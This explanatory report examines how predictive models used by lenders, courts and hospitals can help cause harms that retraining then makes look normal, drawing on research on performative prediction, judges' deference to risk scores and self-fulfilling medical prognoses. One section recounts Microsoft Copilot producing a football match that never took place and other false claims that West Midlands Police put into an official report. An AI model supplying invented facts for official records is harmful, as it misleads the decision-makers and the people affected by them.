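# How AI models, the institutions that use them and the data they leave behind can make harm look normal

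## The cycle and its parts

Institutions use predictive models to decide whom to lend to, whom to hire, where to send police officers and which patients to treat first. These decisions affect people's lives and the data that the institution later holds about them. If the institution fits its next model to those data, they include the effects of the first model, usually with nothing to mark them as effects. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Many such loops are harmless and some are useful. A loop is worrying when a model helps to cause a harm, the harm enters the data as an ordinary fact, the next model is fitted to those data, and the people who rely on that model come to see the harm as normal.

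### An invented lender

Suppose a lender trains a model on its old loan records to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default. When the estimate is high, the lender still makes the loan but charges a higher interest rate to cover its expected losses. Higher payments are harder to meet, so some borrowers who would have repaid at the ordinary rate default. A year later the lender trains a new model on records that include these loans. Similar applicants now look riskier than before, so the new model's estimates for them go up, and the lender raises their interest rates. An audit of the records would find no error, because the defaults happened, the clerks entered them correctly, and the model fits them.

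*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with a bank of this kind. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes up the example and suggests having the model estimate the risk of default at a given interest rate. That might solve the problem with the rates, but only if the lender has charged similar people different rates. If every applicant of a certain kind paid the high rate, the records can't show what would have happened at the ordinary rate. The change also doesn't address a second effect, which is that applicants find out what the model rewards and rearrange their finances to suit it.

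The lender's cycle has four links. The first is adoption, which happens when an institution uses a model's output in a way that changes what the institution does. A lender that computes risk scores but charges everybody the same rate has not adopted the model. The second link is a changed outcome or a changed record. The higher rate changed an outcome, because people defaulted who otherwise would not have. If the lender had rejected the same applicants, it would have left a gap in the record instead, because it would never have found out whether they would repay. The third link is retraining, which carries the change into the next model. The fourth is a changed baseline. The baseline is the state against which people or models judge whether something is a change or a harm. If the lender's staff compare this year's defaults with last year's, and last year's already include defaults caused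 by the high rates, this year looks unremarkable.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its predictions as close as possible to the known outcomes of past cases. Retraining means fitting the model again on data that the institution gathered after the model went into use. A model fitted to old data gets worse as the world changes, and the usual response, as Perdomo and colleagues note, is to retrain often as new data arrive. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, observes that this response is always available. AI developers increasingly retrain on data from users' interactions with their systems, according to Banihashem, Collina and colleagues in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*. Outsiders can seldom observe retraining. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, reviewed research on recommender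 systems and found only a handful of studies that examine the loop itself, and no information on how often platforms retrain. Researchers therefore tend to assume that these platforms retrain, without observing it.

A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed ones. For example, about 20% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 20% chance of default do default. Calibration is the basic test of whether a probability forecast is valid. The lender's first model would probably fail it, because that model learned from loans at ordinary interest rates and underestimates how many people default at high ones. Retraining can correct this, but it also removes the clearest sign that anything had happened. A calibrated model can help cause the harm it correctly predicts. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that someone who looks only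 at the data from such a model might conclude that it has no influence on events and simply predicts them very well.

### Harm, and three ways of becoming normal

To call something a harm is to compare it with something else. In what follows, a harm is a setback measured against what would have happened without the model's use. This is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn that account into a formula. Write U for how well off a person is. Then

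harm = expected value of max(0, U under the comparison action − U under the actual one).

The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the comparison. If a borrower paid less because the model rated them safe, that benefit does not cancel the harm to somebody else.

Their medical example shows why outcome figures alone are not enough to tell whether a decision caused harm. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but 10% of all patients die under the second treatment who would have lived without it, while the first causes no such deaths. Similarly, the lender's list of defaults does not separate borrowers who defaulted because of the high rate from those who would have defaulted anyway.

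People can also disagree about the right comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a hospital that reads brain scans with an automated system that is more accurate overall than human doctors. The system misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human reader would have found. The hospital might answer that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other results the same policy could have produced. If everyone accepts the hospital's comparison, the death is no longer counted as a harm, although nothing about it has changed. This is a small example of a changed baseline, and it is why this report fixes the comparison as "without the model's use".

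The comparative account has serious critics. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, thinks the counterexamples look fatal and would replace the notion of harm altogether. In one case, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple comparison finds no harm, which seems plainly wrong. Beckers and colleagues respond with a fuller definition of causation that lets us hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked. The same puzzle arises in lending. A borrower whom every other lender would have charged the same high rate is no worse off for having chosen this one. If all the lenders use the same model, the useful comparison is with a market in which none of them does.

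"Normalise" is equally ambiguous, because it can mean three things that can happen separately. A harm can become frequent. It can become a model's default, meaning what the model predicts or produces unless something in the case points elsewhere. Or it can become acceptable to people, who stop objecting or stop noticing. At the lender, unpaid loans become more frequent, and retraining then makes a high risk estimate the model's starting point for applicants of that kind. We would need evidence about loan officers, regulators and the borrowers themselves to know whether they come to think this is fair.

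Strictly, normalisation is the process by which a harmful state becomes the baseline, so that people or models stop counting it as harm. A harm can become more common without being normalised. For example, everyone at the lender might know that defaults have gone up and blame the interest rates.

### Biased models and drifting data

A model can be biased without creating the cycle. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) illustrates this static bias with the standard example, Amazon's recruitment tool. The tool learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down female candidates, and Amazon abandoned it. Its bias came from earlier human decisions. To complete the cycle, Amazon would have had to hire people based on the tool's scores and then train a new version on their records. Correcting the old records might be enough to fix a model that learned its bias from the past,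 but if the model's own use keeps adding bias to the data, the bias will return when the model is retrained.

Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates external shifts, such as an ageing population at a hospital, from internal ones, such as a triage system that alters which patients arrive. A recession would raise defaults at the invented lender even if it had no model. The lender's records alone may not show whether a recession or its own rates caused the defaults. To tell them apart, the lender needs evidence from outside the loop, such as a comparison with similar borrowers who kept paying the ordinary rate.

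Retraining a model does not by itself create a feedback loop. A weather service can refit its model every night without creating one, because its forecasts do not affect the next day's temperature.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the most useful account of how a decision can feed back into the process that produced it. Pagan and colleagues sort these loops by the part of the process that the decision alters, and they checked the scheme against 27 papers on the subject.

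| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its new training data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that the model takes in | A borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises |
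| Model | Which cases reach the training data | An employer learns about the skills only of the people it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower default |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. Preparing for a college's entrance test may make a student better educated, which changes the person, or only better at the test, which changes the measurement. An outcome loop closes only if somebody reuses the outcome, for instance as training data. A borrower who defaults because of a high interest rate is harmed either way, but there is no loop if the lender never reuses that outcome. Lending can contain all five loops at once, and they then interact.

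In terms of the four links, the individual and outcome loops change the world, the model loop changes the record, and the sampling and feature loops can do either. The scheme does not cover changes in what people find acceptable, because it describes how data moves through a decision system.

A loop can create an imbalance that was not there at the start. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with two groups of users, one of 496 and one of 504. The second group was, on average, less interested in a certain item. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group matched that group's current share of the platform. After 10,000 steps the second group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed near that level. Pagan and colleagues chose these rules, so the result shows what such a loop can do but does not estimate what happens on any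 real platform.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon return after discharge, and a high score can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Fybish and Susnjak call this dynamic self-negating. The lender's loop, by contrast, is self-fulfilling, because acting on its predictions makes them come true.

### From the bank run to machine learning

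The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts behaviour which makes the belief come true. He argued that the error persists in a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof.

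Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and in discussing it he came close to describing a changed baseline. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion from the unions and from many jobs left those workers with few openings except those employers offered during strikes. The unionists then saw the strikebreaking and took it for a plain fact about Black workers, though they had helped to cause it. To test which came first, Merton pointed to industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers, and where Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared. He reported this in one sentence without figures, but it is the right kind of comparison because it looks at what happens once the exclusion stops. The invented lender differs from Merton's definition in one respect, since his prophecy is false at the outset and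 the lender's first model may have been perfectly accurate about the loans it learned from.

Economists had already studied the problem in terms of forecasting. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative public forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied that a public forecast can influence events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, explain that this argument requires only that the outcome respond to the forecast without sudden jumps. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later narrowed the claim by showing that a correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very limited class of data. This work was about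 whether a public forecast could be right, but a forecast of the lender's defaults could be right in this sense and leave the borrowers no better off.

The idea has since had other names, including "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction", both listed in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter. The usual name in computer science is performativity, meaning the power of a prediction to change the thing it predicts. The term came from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, by way of the sociology of finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how MacKenzie and Millo, writing in that field in 2003, argued that a famous formula for pricing options had become true by changing how traders behaved.

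Machine learning researchers took up the subject late because their standard theory assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the source of its data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in a paper that first appeared in 2020. The economists of the 1950s had considered one central forecast about a whole economy, while a lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that people may change the information the model takes in as well as the outcome. Researchers in the newer field have mostly looked for models that still work well once their predictions have influenced the data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to treating performativity as a technical problem to solve, arguing that it is a normal feature of every model in use and requires continuous attention from the institutions that run these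 models.

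## When an institution acts on a model's output

The cycle starts with adoption, but people do not always follow a model's recommendations. Much of the best evidence on how often they do comes from American courts, where judges see risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

### From a score to a decision

An institution can connect a model's output to a decision in several ways. The most direct is a threshold. Under the invented lender's protocol, anyone with an estimated risk above 20% might pay the higher rate. The lender chose the 20% cutoff, but a borrower who asks about the rate will probably hear only about the model's estimate. A default is less strict. The software fills in the higher rate, but a loan officer can charge the ordinary one by writing down a reason. Managers can also judge staff by how closely they follow the model, for instance by setting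 targets based on predicted lengths of care. Or an employee can paste an AI-written summary into an official file, which leaves no score or rule to inspect later, and the next reader may not know that a model wrote the summary.

In Kentucky's bail courts, the form of an output affected judges' decisions. Until June 2011, judges saw a risk score for each defendant, without a recommendation. After that, they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright used this change as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges already had the scores, so the recommendation had an effect of its own. Albright suggests that it made mistakes less damaging for judges by reducing their liability. A judge who releases someone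 on an official recommendation can share the blame if that person commits a crime.

Fear of blame also seems to make people follow a model's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how often defendants broke the rules before trial. If judges follow advice partly because it protects them from blame, an institution can increase adoption just by changing who takes the blame for a mistake, without improving the model.

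### Consulting a model and deferring to it

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "delegation" only for a strong kind of reliance. People delegate when they use an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought of their own. Asking a chatbot for background information is not necessarily delegation, but acting on its answer may be.

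The definition concerns ordinary people who consult language models, the programs behind chatbots, but it is just as useful for institutions because it separates delegation from adoption. A loan officer who checks a risk estimate against the applicant's bank statements, agrees with it and raises the rate has adopted the output without delegating to the model. The cycle requires only adoption, but delegation makes errors more likely to get through because nobody is looking for them.

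Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno admit that the evidence for widespread delegation in this strong sense is thin. Most of the studies they cite measure people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people making real decisions. Older research on automation found that people sometimes rely on a machine too much and sometimes reject it after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction psychologists call algorithm aversion. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, where people follow advice more closely if they think it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

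An official who signs a decision may still have delegated it to the model. Officials with hundreds of cases to get through may approve whatever appears on the screen, which is a problem for any law that relies on human oversight.

### How often people follow the advice

Laboratory experiments have found modest effects from algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites one from 2019 in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who saw the advice predicted more accurately than a control group but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. They would have matched it by following it every time, so departing from it made them less accurate on balance. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk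 defendants differed by race.

Figures from real courts look higher. *Man and machine* also reports that judges followed recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American pretrial risk score, 70% of the time. The judges may have deferred to the score a lot or very little, because a judge and an algorithm that draw on the same criminal record will often reach the same answer independently. If, for example, the judges would have matched the recommendation in 65% of cases without seeing it, the advice raised agreement by only five percentage points.

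To measure how much advice influences a judge, researchers need similar cases in which the judge did not see it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe was the first randomised trial of this kind in a real court. They gave a judge the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, so they could compare those cases with the rest.

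Asking judges how much a model affects their decisions is unreliable. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who used the PSA, describes one who thought the training had told judges to follow its recommendations. The trainers had said that judges kept the final decision, but added that nobody could evaluate the model if judges never followed it. Other judges may be influenced more than they realise, since earlier experiments found that people underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. An institution's staff can therefore defer to a model more than they were asked to, and may not be able to report this accurately.

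Several recent studies in *Man and machine* report that people frequently override AI recommendations. Some police officers ignore the "hot spots" that predictive software picks out for patrols. Child-welfare caseworkers also override risk scores, and some evidence suggests that their overrides reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges' use of an algorithm in bail decisions in one American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Some of the difference may come from what judges pay attention to. *Man and machine* reports that judges who outperformed an algorithm were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of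 violence against an adult. Underperforming judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

An override stops the model's output from determining that one decision, but the decision may well be worse than the one the model recommended. Even a bad override can be useful to whoever trains the next model, because it leaves a record of what happened when somebody did not take the advice.

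At some agencies, deference may be close to official policy. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes the court testimony of an officer from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who said that a raid followed a lead from ELITE, a program that maps potential deportation targets and scores its confidence in their addresses. The officer did not know what data lay behind the lead, which fits the definition of delegation well. The paper also quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said ICE officials had described a match by the agency's face-recognition app as "definitive", so that an officer could disregard even an American birth certificate. This is a politician's account of what officials said, and we don't know how often officers have disregarded such documents.

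Deference to a model's output could affect the model's retraining. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine radiologists who confirm an AI system's suggestions while the system learns from their confirmations. A confirmation adds new evidence if the radiologist has examined the scan, but otherwise it only repeats the system's suggestion, and the two look the same in the training data. Because the example is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often radiologists defer.

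### False Copilot output in a police file

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police used false output from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, in arguing that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. The fullest account of the decision to ban them is *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), an inquiry report by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the decision and took advice from a Safety Advisory Group, but the committee concluded that the police were the main influence on it.

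The force had at first planned for Maccabi fans to attend the match against Aston Villa on 6 November. It changed its position after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. On 8 October a police commander recommended that the group review whether away fans should come. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the commander replied on 10 October with a letter about events in Amsterdam. Some of the letter's content came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided to exclude the fans. After heavy public criticism, it met again on 24 October to reconsider. For that meeting the police wrote a longer report, which cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

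Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the following from *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026):

| The force's claim | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
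| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Copilot did not produce all of these errors. The former chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee attributes the West Ham match to Copilot, and says confidential evidence suggests that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Guildford twice told the committee that the match had not come from AI, and corrected this in January 2026.

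The force's handling of the output looks like delegation. Staff used Copilot without authorisation, and the committee found that the force had not done even basic checks. According to Cooke, some of the material in the 24 October report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, which might have caught the errors. The advisory group did not catch them either. The committee faulted the group for challenging the police too little, while Cooke thought the force had argued so emphatically that the group had little or no choice.

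Copilot's effect on the decision is less clear, and the ban might well have happened without it. The force was already leaning against allowing away fans by 8 October, and the invented match reached the group only after its original decision. The IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, has described the 24 October briefing as underpinning the ban, but the committee's chronology puts the decision eight days earlier. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the false claims in their oral briefing on 16 October, although those in the earlier letter would have been in the commanders' minds. Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view. The danger was also partly real, since the force had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves.

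Even so, this was adoption, because the output changed the evidence that the police gave to the advisory group. One officer also told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the report. The case shows a changed record too, but there is no evidence that anyone later trained a model on these documents.

The false record didn't last long, either. *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the claims, and the two inquiries compared them with official Dutch reports. By August 2026 the IOPC was investigating the conduct of five people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches, but it had not reached findings. Thorne reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that forces in England and Wales have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

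### When many institutions use the same model

Outsiders could expose the errors in Birmingham because the Dutch police had their own records, made without Copilot. Such independent checks become scarcer when many institutions depend on one model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, drawing on 2021 work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, explain that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, society may be worse off even if the algorithm makes each of them more accurate.

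Suppose three lenders use different models, each of which overestimates the risk of one good applicant in ten, and the models' mistakes are independent. The chance that all three overestimate a given good applicant's risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The lenders then all switch to the same, more accurate model, which makes this mistake with only one good applicant in twenty. Each lender now makes fewer mistakes, but 5% of good applicants are offered a high interest rate by all three, fifty times as many as before.

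The mistakes are also harder to find when lenders share a model. With three separate models, 99% of the good applicants whose risk the first lender overestimates could get the ordinary rate from at least one of the others. If they borrowed there and repaid, their credit records would show that the first lender was wrong. With one shared model, none of them would get the ordinary rate anywhere, and no lender would have a record showing that the model was wrong. The same problem could arise if most landlords in a city used the same rent-setting software.

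Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, because models from different companies often learn from similar data and so share some of their mistakes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think language models could create a similar monoculture of advice, depending on how many companies supply them, how similar their answers are and how closely people follow them. Algorithm aversion would weaken the effect, because a loan officer who distrusts the shared model and charges the ordinary rate anyway creates a record that would otherwise be missing.

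### Whether institutions can still correct themselves

Comparison is only useful if somebody in the institution is willing and able to act on it. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors at Boston University, argues that AI weakens this ability in courts, universities, the press and democratic government, and calls current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions. In Hartzog and Silbey's view, institutions survive because people inside them question rules, argue about them and gradually change them. They argue that AI systems erode the expertise people need for this, remove the moments when people would stop to argue, and isolate people from one another.

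The point about cutting out arguments matters most for the cycle. Hartzog and Silbey say that when an insurer uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay, patients may learn only that their costs have gone up, not whether there was a good reason, and they can't dispute a rule they can't see. Staff also lose the chance to object, and an AI system that replaces them has no job to risk and no motive to challenge its superiors. Hartzog and Silbey use Stanislav Petrov as an example of what an institution could lose. He was the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error.

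Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply, whose abstract is reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real courts and universities often fall well short of that. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help may be no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, accepts that many of the institutions' weaknesses predate AI, but credits Hartzog and Silbey with attending to how institutions work and not only to what they produce. He reads Perlman as weighing harms against benefits, and Hartzog and Silbey as urging precaution against a loss that might be irreversible.

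Judges can still reject an algorithm's advice, which counts against the idea that AI leaves no room for dissent. But most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did no better than chance when they overrode it, so the freedom to disagree is not enough to ensure that an institution can correct its mistakes. In Birmingham, the answer to Perlman's question is mixed. AI played no part when an officer threw away the handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police, or when the force failed to consult local Jewish representatives before the ban. But without Copilot, the West Ham match would probably never have entered the file.

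## Predictions that bring about their own outcome

When an institution acts on a model's prediction, it can help bring about the predicted outcome. The model then looks accurate, and it can even score better because of the harm it does.

### How a model changes its own data

Researchers define performativity with a distribution map, D, where D(h) is the distribution of the data that an institution collects while it uses model h. When the invented lender replaces its model, some applicants pay different rates, different people default, and the data change. Weather forecasts are not performative, because D(h) is the same for every h.

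In the basic version of this framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the data depend only on the model now in use. Lending doesn't quite fit this, because a default stays on a borrower's credit file long after the lender has replaced the model that raised their interest rate.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a case in which the prediction changes only the outcome. In its simplest form:

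outcome = stable signal + β × prediction

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The feedback strength, β, is how much the outcome changes when the prediction changes by one unit. If β is 0.4, raising an applicant's predicted risk from 20% to 30% raises their actual risk by 4 percentage points. A lender that tests its new model on old records will miss this increase, because the old model predicted a 20% risk for such applicants. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this error grows with both the feedback strength and the gap between the two models' predictions.

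Predictions are self-fulfilling when β is positive, because they move the outcome closer to what was predicted, and self-defeating, or self-negating, when β is negative, because they move it further away. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it stops being the fastest.

Whether β is positive or negative depends on how the institution responds to the prediction. Using the same model, a lender could respond to a high estimate of default risk by charging a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, or by offering free debt advice, which might prevent it.

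Performative effects also occur outside lending. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite the property company Zillow, whose house-price estimates affect what houses sell for, and the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when others expect more of them.

### Four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) sets out four conditions that a prediction must meet to fulfil itself. Its main example is an invented coma patient called Chris. Tests of Chris's brain activity point to a "poor outcome", which means death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors therefore withdraw life support, and Chris dies.

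The first condition is credibility, meaning that somebody treats the prediction as reliable. A family may believe it because they trust the doctor. Staff may accept it just because it appears on a monitor. Mertens calls this default credibility, and it can easily lead to delegation. Mertens thinks that attaching a probability to a prediction usually makes people trust it more, even though it ought to remind them that the prediction is uncertain.

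The second condition is employment, which means that somebody uses the prediction. This is close to adoption, but Mertens also counts small acts such as telling the family what to expect. The third is employment sensitivity, which means that those acts can affect the outcome. The survival of a patient on a ventilator, for example, is very sensitive to a decision to switch it off. The fourth is realisation, which means that those acts bring about the predicted outcome. If doctors remove a ventilator and the patient keeps breathing, the prediction has not fulfilled itself, and the doctors find out that they were wrong.

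Usually they don't find out. Mertens compares two more invented patients, Avery and Blake, who both die after doctors act on a poor prognosis. Avery would have died anyway, while Blake would have recovered without severe disability. Mertens calls Avery's prognosis an operative self-fulfilling prophecy, because it changed only how the outcome came about, and Blake's a transformative one, because it changed the outcome itself.

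Compared with what would have happened without it, the prognosis harmed only Blake. Merton's original definition would also cover only Blake's case, because it requires the prediction to be false at the start. Mertens still calls Avery's prognosis self-fulfilling, although one could object that this stretches the term because the prognosis was simply correct. Mertens compares it to a boxer's death from an opponent's blow, which killed him even if his heart would have failed soon afterwards.

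There is also a practical reason to keep both categories. Ten Averys would leave the same hospital records as five Averys and five Blakes, so neither the doctors nor a model trained on those records could tell how often the prognosis had been wrong.

Doctors often know about this problem but still have to decide whether to withdraw treatment. Keeping everyone on life support burdens patients and families and takes up beds that other people need. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an earlier article on prognosis in coma, accepts that withdrawing treatment can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, the doctors will not learn from the mistake.

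### A harmful model with a better score

Hospitals usually judge a model by its results over many patients. The most common test is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above people who won't. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every estimate would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUC.

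*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical hospital to show that a model can have a good AUC and still harm patients. The hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients with them get low scores and lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

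Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented survival figures:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | All get radiotherapy, 40 survive | None get radiotherapy, 20 survive |
| Slow-growing tumours | All get radiotherapy, 70 survive | All get radiotherapy, 70 survive |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Before the change, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which makes 9,900 possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 4,200 pairs, the survivor had the slow-growing tumour and the other patient had the fast-growing one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,500, both had the same kind of tumour, so the pair is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore (4,200 + 2,250) ÷ 9,900, or about 0.65. After the change, 20 more patients die. There are still 9,900 pairs, but now 5,600 are ranked correctly and 3,700 are ties, so the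 AUC is (5,600 + 1,850) ÷ 9,900, or about 0.75. The additional deaths improved the model's score because it had already ranked those patients at the bottom.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's average outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital starts using it, so a model that changed nothing would count as self-fulfilling. This definition differs from Mertens's idea because it describes a test result.

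Their main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. It applies to a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. The hospital treats patients whose score is above a threshold. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The hospital used to treat everyone or no one.
- It now treats one group and not the other.
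- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, if the hospital treats the patients with the better outlook and the treatment makes neither group worse, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital has also taken an effective treatment away from the other group, the model is harmful.

The theorem holds regardless of how accurate the model was on the hospital's old data, so picking the most accurate model does not protect against harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

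Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, so we don't know how often this happens in hospitals. Some doctors do use predictions to limit treatment, though. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are partly meant to stop doctors overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Withholding a treatment causes no harm if the treatment is futile for those patients, but the score's accuracy cannot establish that it is. Hospitals also rarely treat everyone or no one, and the paper leaves more complicated policies to future work.

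### Calibration before and after use

The AUC doesn't reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, but a calibration check would show that something had changed. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. However, poor calibration alone doesn't show whether the change was for the better, because the model would have been just as badly calibrated if 60% had survived.

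A second theorem from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Being calibrated before means that the prediction for each group equals the group's old survival rate, and being calibrated after means that it equals the new one, so the two rates must be the same. Either the hospital treated the group as it always had, or the change in treatment had no effect on survival. In this setting, a hospital that trusts only models that stay calibrated will trust only models that made no difference to its patients' survival rates.

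The result is less clear-cut for a model that uses many facts about each patient. Different kinds of patients can then have the same score. If using the model helps some of them and harms others, the effects could cancel out and leave the model calibrated.

Retraining would restore calibration here, as it could for the invented lender. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that prediction would be accurate as long as the hospital didn't treat them.

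Perdomo proved that a model can be calibrated on data it has shaped and still explain none of the variation in people's outcomes. If teachers at a school responded strongly enough to a model, each pupil's chance of passing would become whatever the model predicted. If it predicted 50% for every pupil, half of them would pass. The forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show which pupils would pass. If it predicted 100% for every pupil, they would all pass, and the forecast would again be perfectly calibrated. Calibration would give the school no reason to prefer the second forecast, although half the pupils would fail under the first.

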